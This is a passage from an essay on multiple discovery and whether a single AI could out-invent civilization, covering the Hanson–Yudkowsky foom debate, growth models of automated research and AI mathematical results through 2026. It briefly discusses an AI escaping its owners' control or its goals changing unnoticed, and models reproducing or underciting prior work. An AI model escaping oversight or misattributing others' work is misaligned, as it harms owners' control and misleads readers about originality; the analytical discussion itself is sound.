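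Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, explain why published answers to Erdős's problems were hard to find. A 1984 paper settled one problem, about a certain integral, but it dealt with a more general class of functions and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question. Another solution was a side remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. For a third problem, GPT-5 recombined ideas on a very small scale by finding a partial answer in a paper on a slightly different question and adding the short argument that connected the two.

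*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider search that Google DeepMind ran that December. The team gave an AI system 700 problems that the site listed as open, and it produced meaningful, correct answers to 13. For five of these, it found a published solution. For three more, it worked out its own solution, and people later found an earlier one. The other five seemed to be new, though the team had counted nine before it finished checking. The team concluded that the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

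Some mathematicians solved Erdős's problems without knowing that anyone wanted the answer. A 1981 paper settled one in passing, apparently without its writers knowing that Erdős had asked about it. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to another in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025), which discusses Hall's example, raises the question of how many other problems people solved before Erdős posed them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Erdős himself had settled one of the "open" problems in 1977. Two young enthusiasts announced on Christmas morning that an AI had solved it, and learned of his solution a few hours later.

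*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the entries on a public list of AI work on Erdős's problems up to June 2026. AI had helped search the literature on 77 problems. With little human help, it had also produced answers to 81 problems that had no known earlier solution, and for 24 of these, or 30 percent, people later found comparable work. The percentage is approximate because the list includes partial and incorrect answers. It is also weak evidence about major discoveries, since *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes many of the problems that AI has solved as obscure and forgotten, although it names exceptions.

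An AI's rediscovery may also not be independent. Two computer scientists asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years, and it gave an elegant proof. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof almost three years earlier, so the model had apparently reproduced it without naming the source. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". Correns may have done something similar if he read Mendel's paper in 1896 and forgot it.

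Literature searches still miss some answers that have already been published. In October 2026, *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a carefully selected collection of open problems, removed a problem because someone had already published the answer. Such searches also depend on someone having written down the question. Erdős left more than a thousand written problems, but hardly anyone in the 1870s was asking the question that Mendel had answered.

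## The argument about a single superhuman AI, from 2008

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event Yudkowsky called "foom". Both expected machines to surpass people eventually. Hanson doubted that one small project could reach that point far ahead of everyone else, because he thought progress came from many small contributions.

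### Small innovations or deep insights

In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* and the blog posts that followed, Hanson (2008) described what people inherit from the past as a huge stock of innovations in bodies, minds and economic habits. Most of it is what he called content, useful pieces that competing people add a few at a time. Changes to the overall design, or architecture, are rarer.

Yudkowsky thought intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights. He expected a well-designed mind to learn more than a person from less data, so a few programmers and a large store of electronic text would be enough to teach it. Once it could redesign itself, each improvement would help it find the next. He thought its abilities might then increase enormously within a week, though he said his argument would still hold if it took two years.

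He also argued that scientists spend most of their effort on false leads and silly ideas. He thought correcting such flaws would make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times as fast. Hanson replied that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell anyone how to build a car. The thousandfold figure also depends on a better mind being able to recognise a false lead without following it. Jones assumed something similar when he said people discard most bad combinations at a glance, whereas in Weitzman's model they have to pay to test each one.

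Hanson returned to the subject on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2014, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He asked how a project with a tiny share of the world's resources could innovate faster than everyone else combined. If better software helps people write better software, it helps the project's rivals too. The project could keep its improvements secret, but it would lose the income from selling them. Hanson compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith building an industry by himself.

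In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) summarised, he compared intelligence to an economy made up of many industries. An insight might put one firm far ahead in its own industry, but not in all the others. In 2023, in *What are reasonable AI fears*, he argued that technologies rarely advance in one big jump, improve many abilities at once, or stay secret inside one project for long. He put the chance of a lone AI escaping its owners' control at well under 1 percent. That estimate also covers the chance that the AI's goals change radically without its owners noticing, so it isn't his estimate of how likely one AI is to out-invent the world.

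Later AI systems give some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content better than Yudkowsky's expectation that a mind would need little data. Several companies also have models of similar ability, so no project has kept a large lead. But one model can write software, prove theorems and draft contracts, and a better version is usually better at all three, which fits poorly with Hanson's comparison to separate industries.

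### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, made the population argument directly in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He wrote that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, tools and other people. He argued that no individual could build a superhuman AI because it would take a whole civilization, and inferred that such an AI could not build a better one alone either. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

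He added that the most intelligent people don't take over the world or solve every outstanding problem, and that science advances at a roughly constant pace even though the effort keeps growing. One reason he gave is what Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge.

Yudkowsky replied that Chollet's inference is valid only if no single agent could get much further on a problem than civilization had. The game of Go is a counterexample. People had built up knowledge of it over many generations, but in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games.

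That disproves the general rule, but Go is an unusually favourable case. A computer can play out a game at almost no cost and determine the winner with certainty, while medicines and engines need slow, expensive physical tests.

Yudkowsky also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with the help of four chess masters. He took this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently because speech carries so little information. The game shows that a thousand brains are not a thousand times as good as one, but it is a poor model of invention, because everyone saw the same board and so nobody held a part that the others needed. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players.

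On the burden of knowledge, Yudkowsky pointed out that every person has to start learning from nothing, whereas a computer can copy knowledge from another computer. This is a strong reply. In the earlier example, trying every pair among forty ideas took at least 78 people, but one mind that held all forty could do it alone.

### Henrich on populations of AIs

In his 2025 interview with Henrich, Patel suggested that the collective brain theory makes a single, extremely powerful superintelligence less likely. Henrich agreed and said people wrongly credit individual brainpower for what networks of minds achieved over long periods.

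Patel thought the same theory implied that a society of AIs could be extraordinarily inventive. AIs could copy everything they know, communicate without words, and run in billions of copies. He said people would be like the isolated Tasmanians by comparison. Henrich saw great potential for expanding the collective brain, though he said he had no strong opinions about it. He was more interested in AI that helps groups of people solve problems, because people have things they care about and want to invent.

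One of his worries was that a population of AIs would be too much alike. Merton's ten independent teams each had a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, which gave a 65 percent chance that at least one would succeed. Ten copies of an AI that always try the same approach would together have only a 10 percent chance.

Henrich also worried about losing copying mistakes, since many innovations began with one. In his 2004 formula, α is the loss in copying and β is the variation. Exact digital copying makes α zero, and if it also makes β zero, skill never changes, however many copies there are.

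But a little variation is enough for skill to improve. If a million AIs lose nothing in copying and vary a tenth as much as human learners, their skill rises by 1.44 times the human β per generation. A thousand people learning a skill with an α/β of 7 improve by only 0.48 times β per generation, and their generations are much longer. Programmers can add variation by making an AI's choices partly random, but someone still has to find out which variations are improvements.

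His third concern was that wars, pandemics and economic crises constantly give people new problems and new information. An AI population that worked only in simulations would miss these shocks, but one that ran factories and hospitals would encounter many of them. Henrich also doubted that an AI would have thought of some social innovations, such as the small monogamous families that he believes transformed Europe. Nobody designed those families for that purpose, and their effects took centuries to appear, so a faster thinker might have had no advantage.

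### The inference in five steps

The argument from human history to the limits of a single AI has five steps:

1. Human inventions come mostly from populations that share and combine ideas, and differences in individual ability matter little.
2. This would also be true of minds far more able than any person.
3. A superhuman AI would be one such mind, with the same need to learn from others.
4. Other people would soon have made most of its discoveries anyway.
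5. A single AI could therefore not get far ahead of civilization.

The evidence supports only part of the opening claim. The studies of saloons, flights and star scientists suggest that being well connected matters a great deal, but so does ability.

The extension to superhuman minds is much weaker, because people differ so little from one another. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times as large as other people's or ten thousand times as fast. Yudkowsky also argues from genetics that nearly all people must share any complex mental machinery. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, and evolution could hardly build a complex ability that so few people had.

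The difference between people and chimpanzees is a better guide to what a large change in minds can do, but the two sides interpret it differently. Yudkowsky observes that nobody could have predicted a Moon landing by studying the cleverest chimpanzee. Henrich and Hanson argue that humans stood apart mainly because they could learn from one another. Both can be right, because learning from others is itself a mental ability. When Patel argued that chimpanzees could never develop the scientific method through culture alone, Henrich agreed that it would also take genetic change. Human history is therefore weak evidence about whether minds far beyond the human range would be limited or immensely powerful.

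The idea that an AI would be one isolated mind is the weakest part of the argument. An AI trained on the human record starts with much of what the collective brain has produced, so even one running instance is in a very different position from the stranded explorers Burke and Wills. If a company runs many copies that share what they learn, they form a population. Yudkowsky said it made little difference to him whether a system was one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursued its goals coherently. The collective brain theory may therefore count against his prediction for one running instance but support it for a large group of copies.

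### How far ahead an instant discoverer would be

If others have a 10 percent chance each year of making a given discovery, the rate Clancy suggests for important work, they will need ten years on average (1 divided by 0.1). An AI that made the discovery instantly would therefore bring it forward by about ten years. If their chance were 3 percent a year, the AI would bring it forward by about 33 years.

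Those averages are longer than the 7 and 23 years it takes for the chance of discovery to reach 50 percent, because a few discoveries take far longer than the rest. Uneven chances lengthen the average wait further. If others have a 5 percent yearly chance of making each of half the discoveries and a 15 percent chance of making each of the other half, the average chance is still 10 percent, but the average wait is 13 years.

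The AI's lead would also depend on its rivals. If other companies' systems raised the chance that someone else would make the discovery to 50 percent a year, the first AI would bring the discovery forward by only two years. This illustrates Hanson's argument, since he expected the rest of the world to improve along with any one project.

Discoveries build on one another, so a lead of ten years on each can add up. Suppose ten discoveries form a chain, and each becomes possible only after the one before it. If others had a 10 percent chance each year of making the next discovery, they would need a century on average to make all ten, whereas an instant discoverer would make them all at once. High redundancy therefore limits how much sooner an AI could make any one discovery, but not the total lead it could gain by making many in sequence.

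### Work that cannot be hurried

No real discoverer is instant, because many discoveries depend on experiments that take time. If a share *f* of the work can't be sped up and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, then

total speed-up = 1 / [*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*]

Suppose a fifth of the work is waiting for cells to grow, patients to recover or materials to wear out:

| Speed-up of the other four fifths | Total speed-up |
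|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.98 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times |

Research as a whole becomes at most five times as fast, however fast the AI thinks. The chain of ten discoveries would still take about twenty years, down from a century.

Yudkowsky accepted that such limits exist. He guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast, but could do no new physical experiments, might speed up AI development only fiftyfold. By the formula, that means about 2 percent of the work could not be sped up. He also guessed that computers a thousand times as fast would speed up progress by at most a factor of five. If the true figure were five, researchers would spend 80 percent of their time waiting for computers, and faster thinking alone could speed them up by at most 25 percent. The two guesses are compatible only if the mix of work can change,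 and Yudkowsky expected faster researchers to choose experiments that needed less computing.

An AI could also reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them better. Ajay Agrawal and his colleagues proposed in 2018 that AI could help people search through possible combinations of ideas. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) draws on their work when it models AI as raising research productivity through better search and recombination. In the earlier example based on Weitzman's model, only 1 percent of pairs were useful, so testing cost $100 million for each useful idea. If an AI could make a shortlist in which 10 percent were useful, that cost would fall to $10 million, even if each test were no cheaper or faster.

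If the same improvement cut the waiting to a tenth, the maximum speedup of research would rise from fivefold to fiftyfold. But the AI can cut the waiting this way only when it can predict results from what people already know, which rules out surprises such as Röntgen's discovery of X-rays.

### AI researchers in the growth formula

Economists can estimate the effect of AI researchers by adding them to *L*, the number of researchers in the semi-endogenous formula. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a ratio (1 − φ)/λ of 3.1. A permanent thousandfold increase in researchers would therefore multiply the long-run level of technology by 1,000^(1/3.1), or about nine.

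If research effort would have grown by 4 percent a year anyway, about its average since the 1930s, the increase amounts to 175 years of that growth at once. How quickly the benefits arrive depends on how much the new researchers duplicate one another's work. With a λ of 1, meaning no duplication, technology would reach 3.3 times its present level after one year and 7.4 times after ten. With a λ of 0.5, it would reach 1.4 times its present level after one year and 3.8 times after ten. In both cases, growth would eventually return to its old rate.

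Continued growth in the number of researchers has a larger effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses nearly the same ratio but assumes that, once AI matches human research effort, the effective number of researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade. Technology would then reach about 50 times its starting level, which would take more than 300 years at the normal rate of progress.

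This takes the formula far beyond the conditions in which anyone has measured it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that more researchers help only if research can be divided into useful tasks that people or machines can do at the same time. The standard formula assumes that each doubling of researchers helps by the same proportion, however many there already are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a version in which AIs take the easily divided tasks first, until extra researchers can do almost nothing useful while they wait for one experiment to finish before starting the next. They could avoid some of the delay by reusing old data.

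AI researchers also differ from human ones because a richer economy can build more of them. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in technology raises their number by *e* percent. Substituting this into the formula gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λe − (1 − φ))

Growth accelerates if *e* is greater than (1 − φ)/λ, which is 3.1 using Bloom and colleagues' figures. If the number of AI researchers rises only in proportion to technology, *e* is 1 and growth still slows.

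The outcome changes if machines also do all other work, because they can then build more machines, including those that run AI researchers. The number of researchers can then grow exponentially even if technology does not improve. Any improvement in technology lets machines multiply faster, so growth accelerates even with a ratio of 3.1. This agrees with Trammell and Korinek's review of models of very advanced automation, which concluded that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

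Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, shows how growth can speed up even while ideas get harder to find. In his example, each stage of progress needs twice as many inventors as the one before but leaves the economy able to build ten times as many robot inventors, so each stage takes a fifth as long. If the first stage takes a century, the second takes 20 years and the third takes four. All the stages after the first take no more than 25 years in total, however many there are. Real progress can't pass through infinitely many stages in 25 years, so some physical limit would have to stop this acceleration.

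Making an AI model more efficient has a similar effect to adding chips, since a company can run more copies on the same hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth. If models become more capable but no more efficient, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth in a semi-endogenous model. A single running instance that keeps getting smarter has the same problem as a human population that has stopped growing.

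Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the odds that each of three feedback loops would be strong enough on its own to keep AI progress accelerating: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for making more chips. Making more chips takes factories and suppliers around the world, so the loop with the highest odds is also the hardest for a small project to run alone.

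### Weak links

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones were among the first economists to put AI into models of this kind. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI could in principle make growth accelerate without limit by replacing people who generate ideas, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold growth back. Economists now often call such sectors or tasks weak links, and the 2025 and 2026 papers differ mainly on how long they will last.

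Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the idea to separate research fields. The benefit of AI in each field depends on what share of the tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Higher intelligence could therefore help much more in software design than in cancer treatment, where trials take years.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that calculates almost instantly while a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. He concludes that large gains will come only after machines take over the vast majority of such weak links. Software is about 2 percent of American output, so in a model where weak links strongly limit output, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

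Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that in American economic history, machines improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that automation accounts for about half of past growth. But as machines get better, the tasks people still do become a larger part of the total cost and increasingly determine how fast the economy can grow.

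Their simulations give very different results depending on how quickly AI improves. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes one projection in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and any growth explosion becomes visible some time after 2100. In the simulations' fastest scenario, economic growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come sooner than Jones considers possible, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by then (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026).

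In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research sectors that improve one another. Better software, for example, helps people design better chips, which in turn help them write better software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

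Both sides therefore accept that weak links matter, and the result depends mainly on how fast machines take them over. Davidson and colleagues' simulation is also closer to Hanson's view than its six-year timescale suggests, because the feedback runs through several sectors and the whole economy. A single company would have to buy from those sectors or rebuild them. Yudkowsky thought an AI could avoid this dependence by designing self-replicating molecular machines, but the growth models assume no such technology.

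Economists also have little direct evidence about research that grows this quickly. Bloom and colleagues estimated the ratio of 3.1 from decades in which research effort grew by about 4 percent a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research outside such steady growth among the quantities economists have yet to measure, and proposes surveys and experiments inside AI companies to improve the estimates.

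## AI systems as inventors, 2023 to 2026

The growth models count AI systems as extra researchers but don't include how those systems get their ideas. By the end of 2026, AI systems had made enough discoveries for people to examine where the ideas combined in them came from, and whether the systems had needed to exchange ideas with others.

An early system, FunSearch, works by variation and selection. Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). FunSearch gives a language model two earlier programs, and the model writes a new one meant to improve on them. An automatic scorer runs the new program, and the system keeps the ones that score well. One of its tasks was to find large sets of points on a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and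 FunSearch found one with 512.

FunSearch resembles Arthur and Polak's logic-circuit simulation, except that a model trained on a lot of code, rather than a random process, proposes the changes. FunSearch also keeps its programs in separate groups and periodically replaces the worst groups with programs from the best. The same kind of partial separation helped the students in Montpellier.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the method to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer for about three quarters and beat it for about a fifth. Both systems show that recombination can produce new results when testing is easy, but they work only where a computer can score the answer.

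### A result that a London team had not published

Google's AI co-scientist (2025) is a group of language-model agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tried it on a question they had already answered. They had spent about a decade studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria, and had wanted to know how the same pieces could turn up in so many species. The pieces make their own protein shells but need a tail from a virus to enter a new cell. The team had found that the pieces use tails from many different viruses. After two days, the co-scientist ranked that explanation first among five.

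*New Scientist* reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the team explaining that the pieces steal viral tails, so this apparent multiple, with one human and one artificial discoverer, may not have been fully independent. The team still thought then that a piece could take a tail only from a virus in the same cell, and the system may have succeeded partly because it ignored that restriction. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate bits and that the system had put them together.

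Because of the earlier paper, the case is weaker evidence of originality and better evidence of recombination. Working out which question was worth asking was also part of the discovery, and the London team had already done that. The co-scientist produced only a hypothesis, which the team's experiments had shown to be true.

### 372 problems in mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9 percent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that it fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. For 42 percent there was a complete proof in Lean,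 a language that lets a computer check every step. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Some of the 32 were resolved by people who relied heavily on AI, so the count measures what AI added to mathematics, not what it did alone.

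The figures don't support one possible explanation, which is that computers are good at finding counterexamples because a single case is enough to refute a general claim. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among 372 results, or 21 percent.

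### One prompt and no colleagues

Most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*; Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). Such an agent is a single AI in the narrowest sense, one running instance. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failures took as long, one instance could have worked through all 4,000 problems in about 16 months.

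These runs had no equivalent of the saloon or the café. They are good evidence that an inventor doesn't need colleagues while working on a problem, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't need a population to learn from, because the model had learned from the human record.

However, mathematicians had the same written record, along with conferences, students and one another, and the problems had stayed open. If good ideas to combine and a well-connected community were enough, people would have solved more of them. The difference must lie largely in the solver. The model may draw on more fields than any one person can, or it may just be faster at trying and abandoning approaches. Either explanation counts against the claim that individual ability matters little and supports Yudkowsky's reply on the burden of knowledge.

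A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text from before 1905 and see whether it could derive Einstein's results of that year. If it found special relativity but not the idea that light comes in packets, that would fit the historical evidence that other people were close to the first but not the second.

### Old methods in new proofs

Several of the most famous AI results depend on methods that particular people had invented. One such result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis puts them all on its centre line. Before October 2026, nobody had ruled out zeros in more than a narrowing sliver at the edge. OpenAI's model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. Leech and colleagues report that the 199-page paper proves a new sieve, a tool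 for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

This is recombination in nearly its plainest form. It was one of the results that did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

Elliptic curves are a similar case. A curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a November 2026 article in Quanta Magazine, traces the technique to the mathematician Noam Elkies, who pioneered it in 2006.

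The debt to earlier work is sometimes hard to see. In October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts examined the proof. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and others, November 2026), they accepted it but objected that it did not properly credit the human work it rests on. A reader who relied on the manuscript's citations would therefore have thought the proof more original than it was.

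An AI model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the best counterexample. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. Such proofs usually rely on a code, a systematic way of spreading information over many symbols. Moshkovitz wrote that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the two standard ones. She found the paper almost unreadable, and still suspected that a proof with a more natural code existed.

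Even this code has a recursive construction, and the proof mentions a lot of earlier work, so it is still recombination in the loose sense that covers every invention. No study like Teng's study of drugs has counted how many of these proofs contain a new element.

The model's results had also begun to build on one another. Its proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results in the same release, and four other papers in the release cite the paper on the zeta function. Separate runs that use one another's results form a small research community, even if they never exchanged messages.

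### Two teams with the same model

In July 2026, two teams finished proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day, as Hall describes in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*. The result concerns unclonable encryption, which hides a message so that an interceptor cannot split it into two copies that both become readable once the key is known. Earlier versions were inefficient or needed extra assumptions to be secure. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, proved that an efficient version exists without those assumptions, and so did the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai in California. The two teams submitted their papers three hours apart.

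Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Both teams then gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and credited the model with the core ideas. Ragavan checked its progress every two hours and redirected it when necessary, while Ananth and Sahai used software that makes models pursue and criticise possible solutions.

By Merton's definition this is a doublet, since neither team copied the other. The result would have come at almost the same time without Ragavan, but it might have taken years without the model, because Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. So this case shows that the people were redundant, but not that the model was. A historian who counted only the names on the papers would overestimate how easily others could have made the discovery.

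Such doublets will probably become common. Hall quotes Ananth as saying that when people see an open problem, they now first check whether GPT can solve it. If thousands of researchers put the same question to the same model, they increase the number of discoverers much more than the number of discoveries. That would lower λ in the semi-endogenous formula.

In September 2026 OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes "blow up", meaning that they give a fluid infinite speed. The night before OpenAI announced this, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted that he and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had shown the same for the simpler Euler equations, a step towards the full problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method, according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough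 amid swirl of controversy*.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that Buckmaster and Alpöge's work had influenced OpenAI's proof. He said the model had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method. However, its solution to the full problem used a method similar to theirs, and OpenAI developed it over the weekend after the news supposedly leaked. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge had already published machine-checkable proofs when OpenAI announced its result on a call with reporters.

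The quarrel resembles the one between Bell and Gray and is as hard to settle. There may have been no leak, since Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method, called forcing, and anyone who had read their work could try it.

For another test, the First Proof challenge of February 2026, mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not yet published. Any correct answer from an AI would therefore be a multiple discovery, because the AI couldn't have copied it from its training data. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts at all ten problems. The company thought at least five of the attempts were probably right. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the people who set them found a solution.

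Rivalry between companies also shortens each one's lead. On 20 November, 45 days after OpenAI's result on the zeta function, Alpöge proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's internal Claude models. The world might have had this stronger theorem at about the same time even if OpenAI had never existed.

### Where experiments set the pace

Mathematical proofs need no laboratory, and computers can check them. AI research also happens largely on computers, but it needs long training runs and people to decide what to train. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research.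 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

A doubling is large for a company that was already growing fast, but small compared with the increase in mathematics, where the six-month count of famous problems works out at more than 60 times the average yearly rate from 1992 to 2025. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is rough. Still, the gap is what one would expect if much of AI research is work that faster thinking can't speed up.

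OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) breaks the work down by task. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day. The inventor in this case is a network made up of all the company's agents and the staff who direct them.

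In materials science, ideas already far outnumber tests. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023) used AI to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. Laboratories had independently made 736 of these 380,000, or about 0.2 percent. In Weitzman's model, ideas also far outnumber tests after the sixth round.

Medicine is slower still because patients take time to respond and regulators require trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in a fatal lung disease and to design a molecule that blocks it. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. The company named its candidate in early 2021, but the results of a trial in 71 patients did not appear in *Nature Medicine* until 2025. The results were promising, but a trial of that size can't establish that a drug works.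 Even if better AI cut the first stage to a few hours, patients would get the drug only about 18 months sooner.

Ideas are also hard to judge before anyone tries them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had more than 100 researchers write or judge proposals in language processing. The judges rated an AI's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Ratings of the AI's ideas then fell much further than ratings of the human ideas, and the AI's advantage disappeared. The AI was a 2024 model, so newer ones may do better. But the judges were experts, which suggests that people can't always spot a bad combination at a glance, though Jones's model assumes they can.

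### Similar answers and fewer topics

Henrich's worry that a population of AIs would be too much alike has some support. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues had the model generate 4,000 ideas on each topic. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, and after the first few hundred, most new ideas were near-duplicates of earlier ones.

Models from different companies also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. A metaphor has no right answer, so the models could have differed widely. They probably converge because companies train them on much the same text and towards similar ideas of a good reply.

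How much a company gains by running more copies of a model depends on how independent the runs are. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems it attempted. Ten runs per problem would raise that to about 62 percent if the runs were as independent as Merton's ten teams, but would not raise it at all if they always failed on the same problems. The actual gain is presumably somewhere in between, and separate prompts or partly separated groups of agents could increase it.

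Scientists who use AI may also be converging. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet the range of topics in AI-assisted research was 4.6 percent narrower, and papers that built on the same AI-assisted work were 22 percent less likely to cite one another.

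The study can't show that AI caused all of these changes. AI works best where there is plenty of data, so scientists who use it may move to the same data-rich topics, and more productive scientists may have adopted it first. Most of the papers also predate the language models of 2026 and come from a time when using AI usually meant fitting a statistical model to a dataset. The 4.6 percent narrowing is small. The 22 percent figure is more relevant to recombination, because it suggests that people can crowd into the same area without combining one another's results.

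A system whose own output is monotonous can still add variety to a community of people. No specialist had proposed the code used in the Unique Games proof. On another problem, which Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007, OpenAI's model proved the opposite of what most experts had expected. Other people can use such results in their own inventions only after somebody understands them. When Aaronson wrote, the day after the release, it appeared that humans had so far understood almost none of the proofs.
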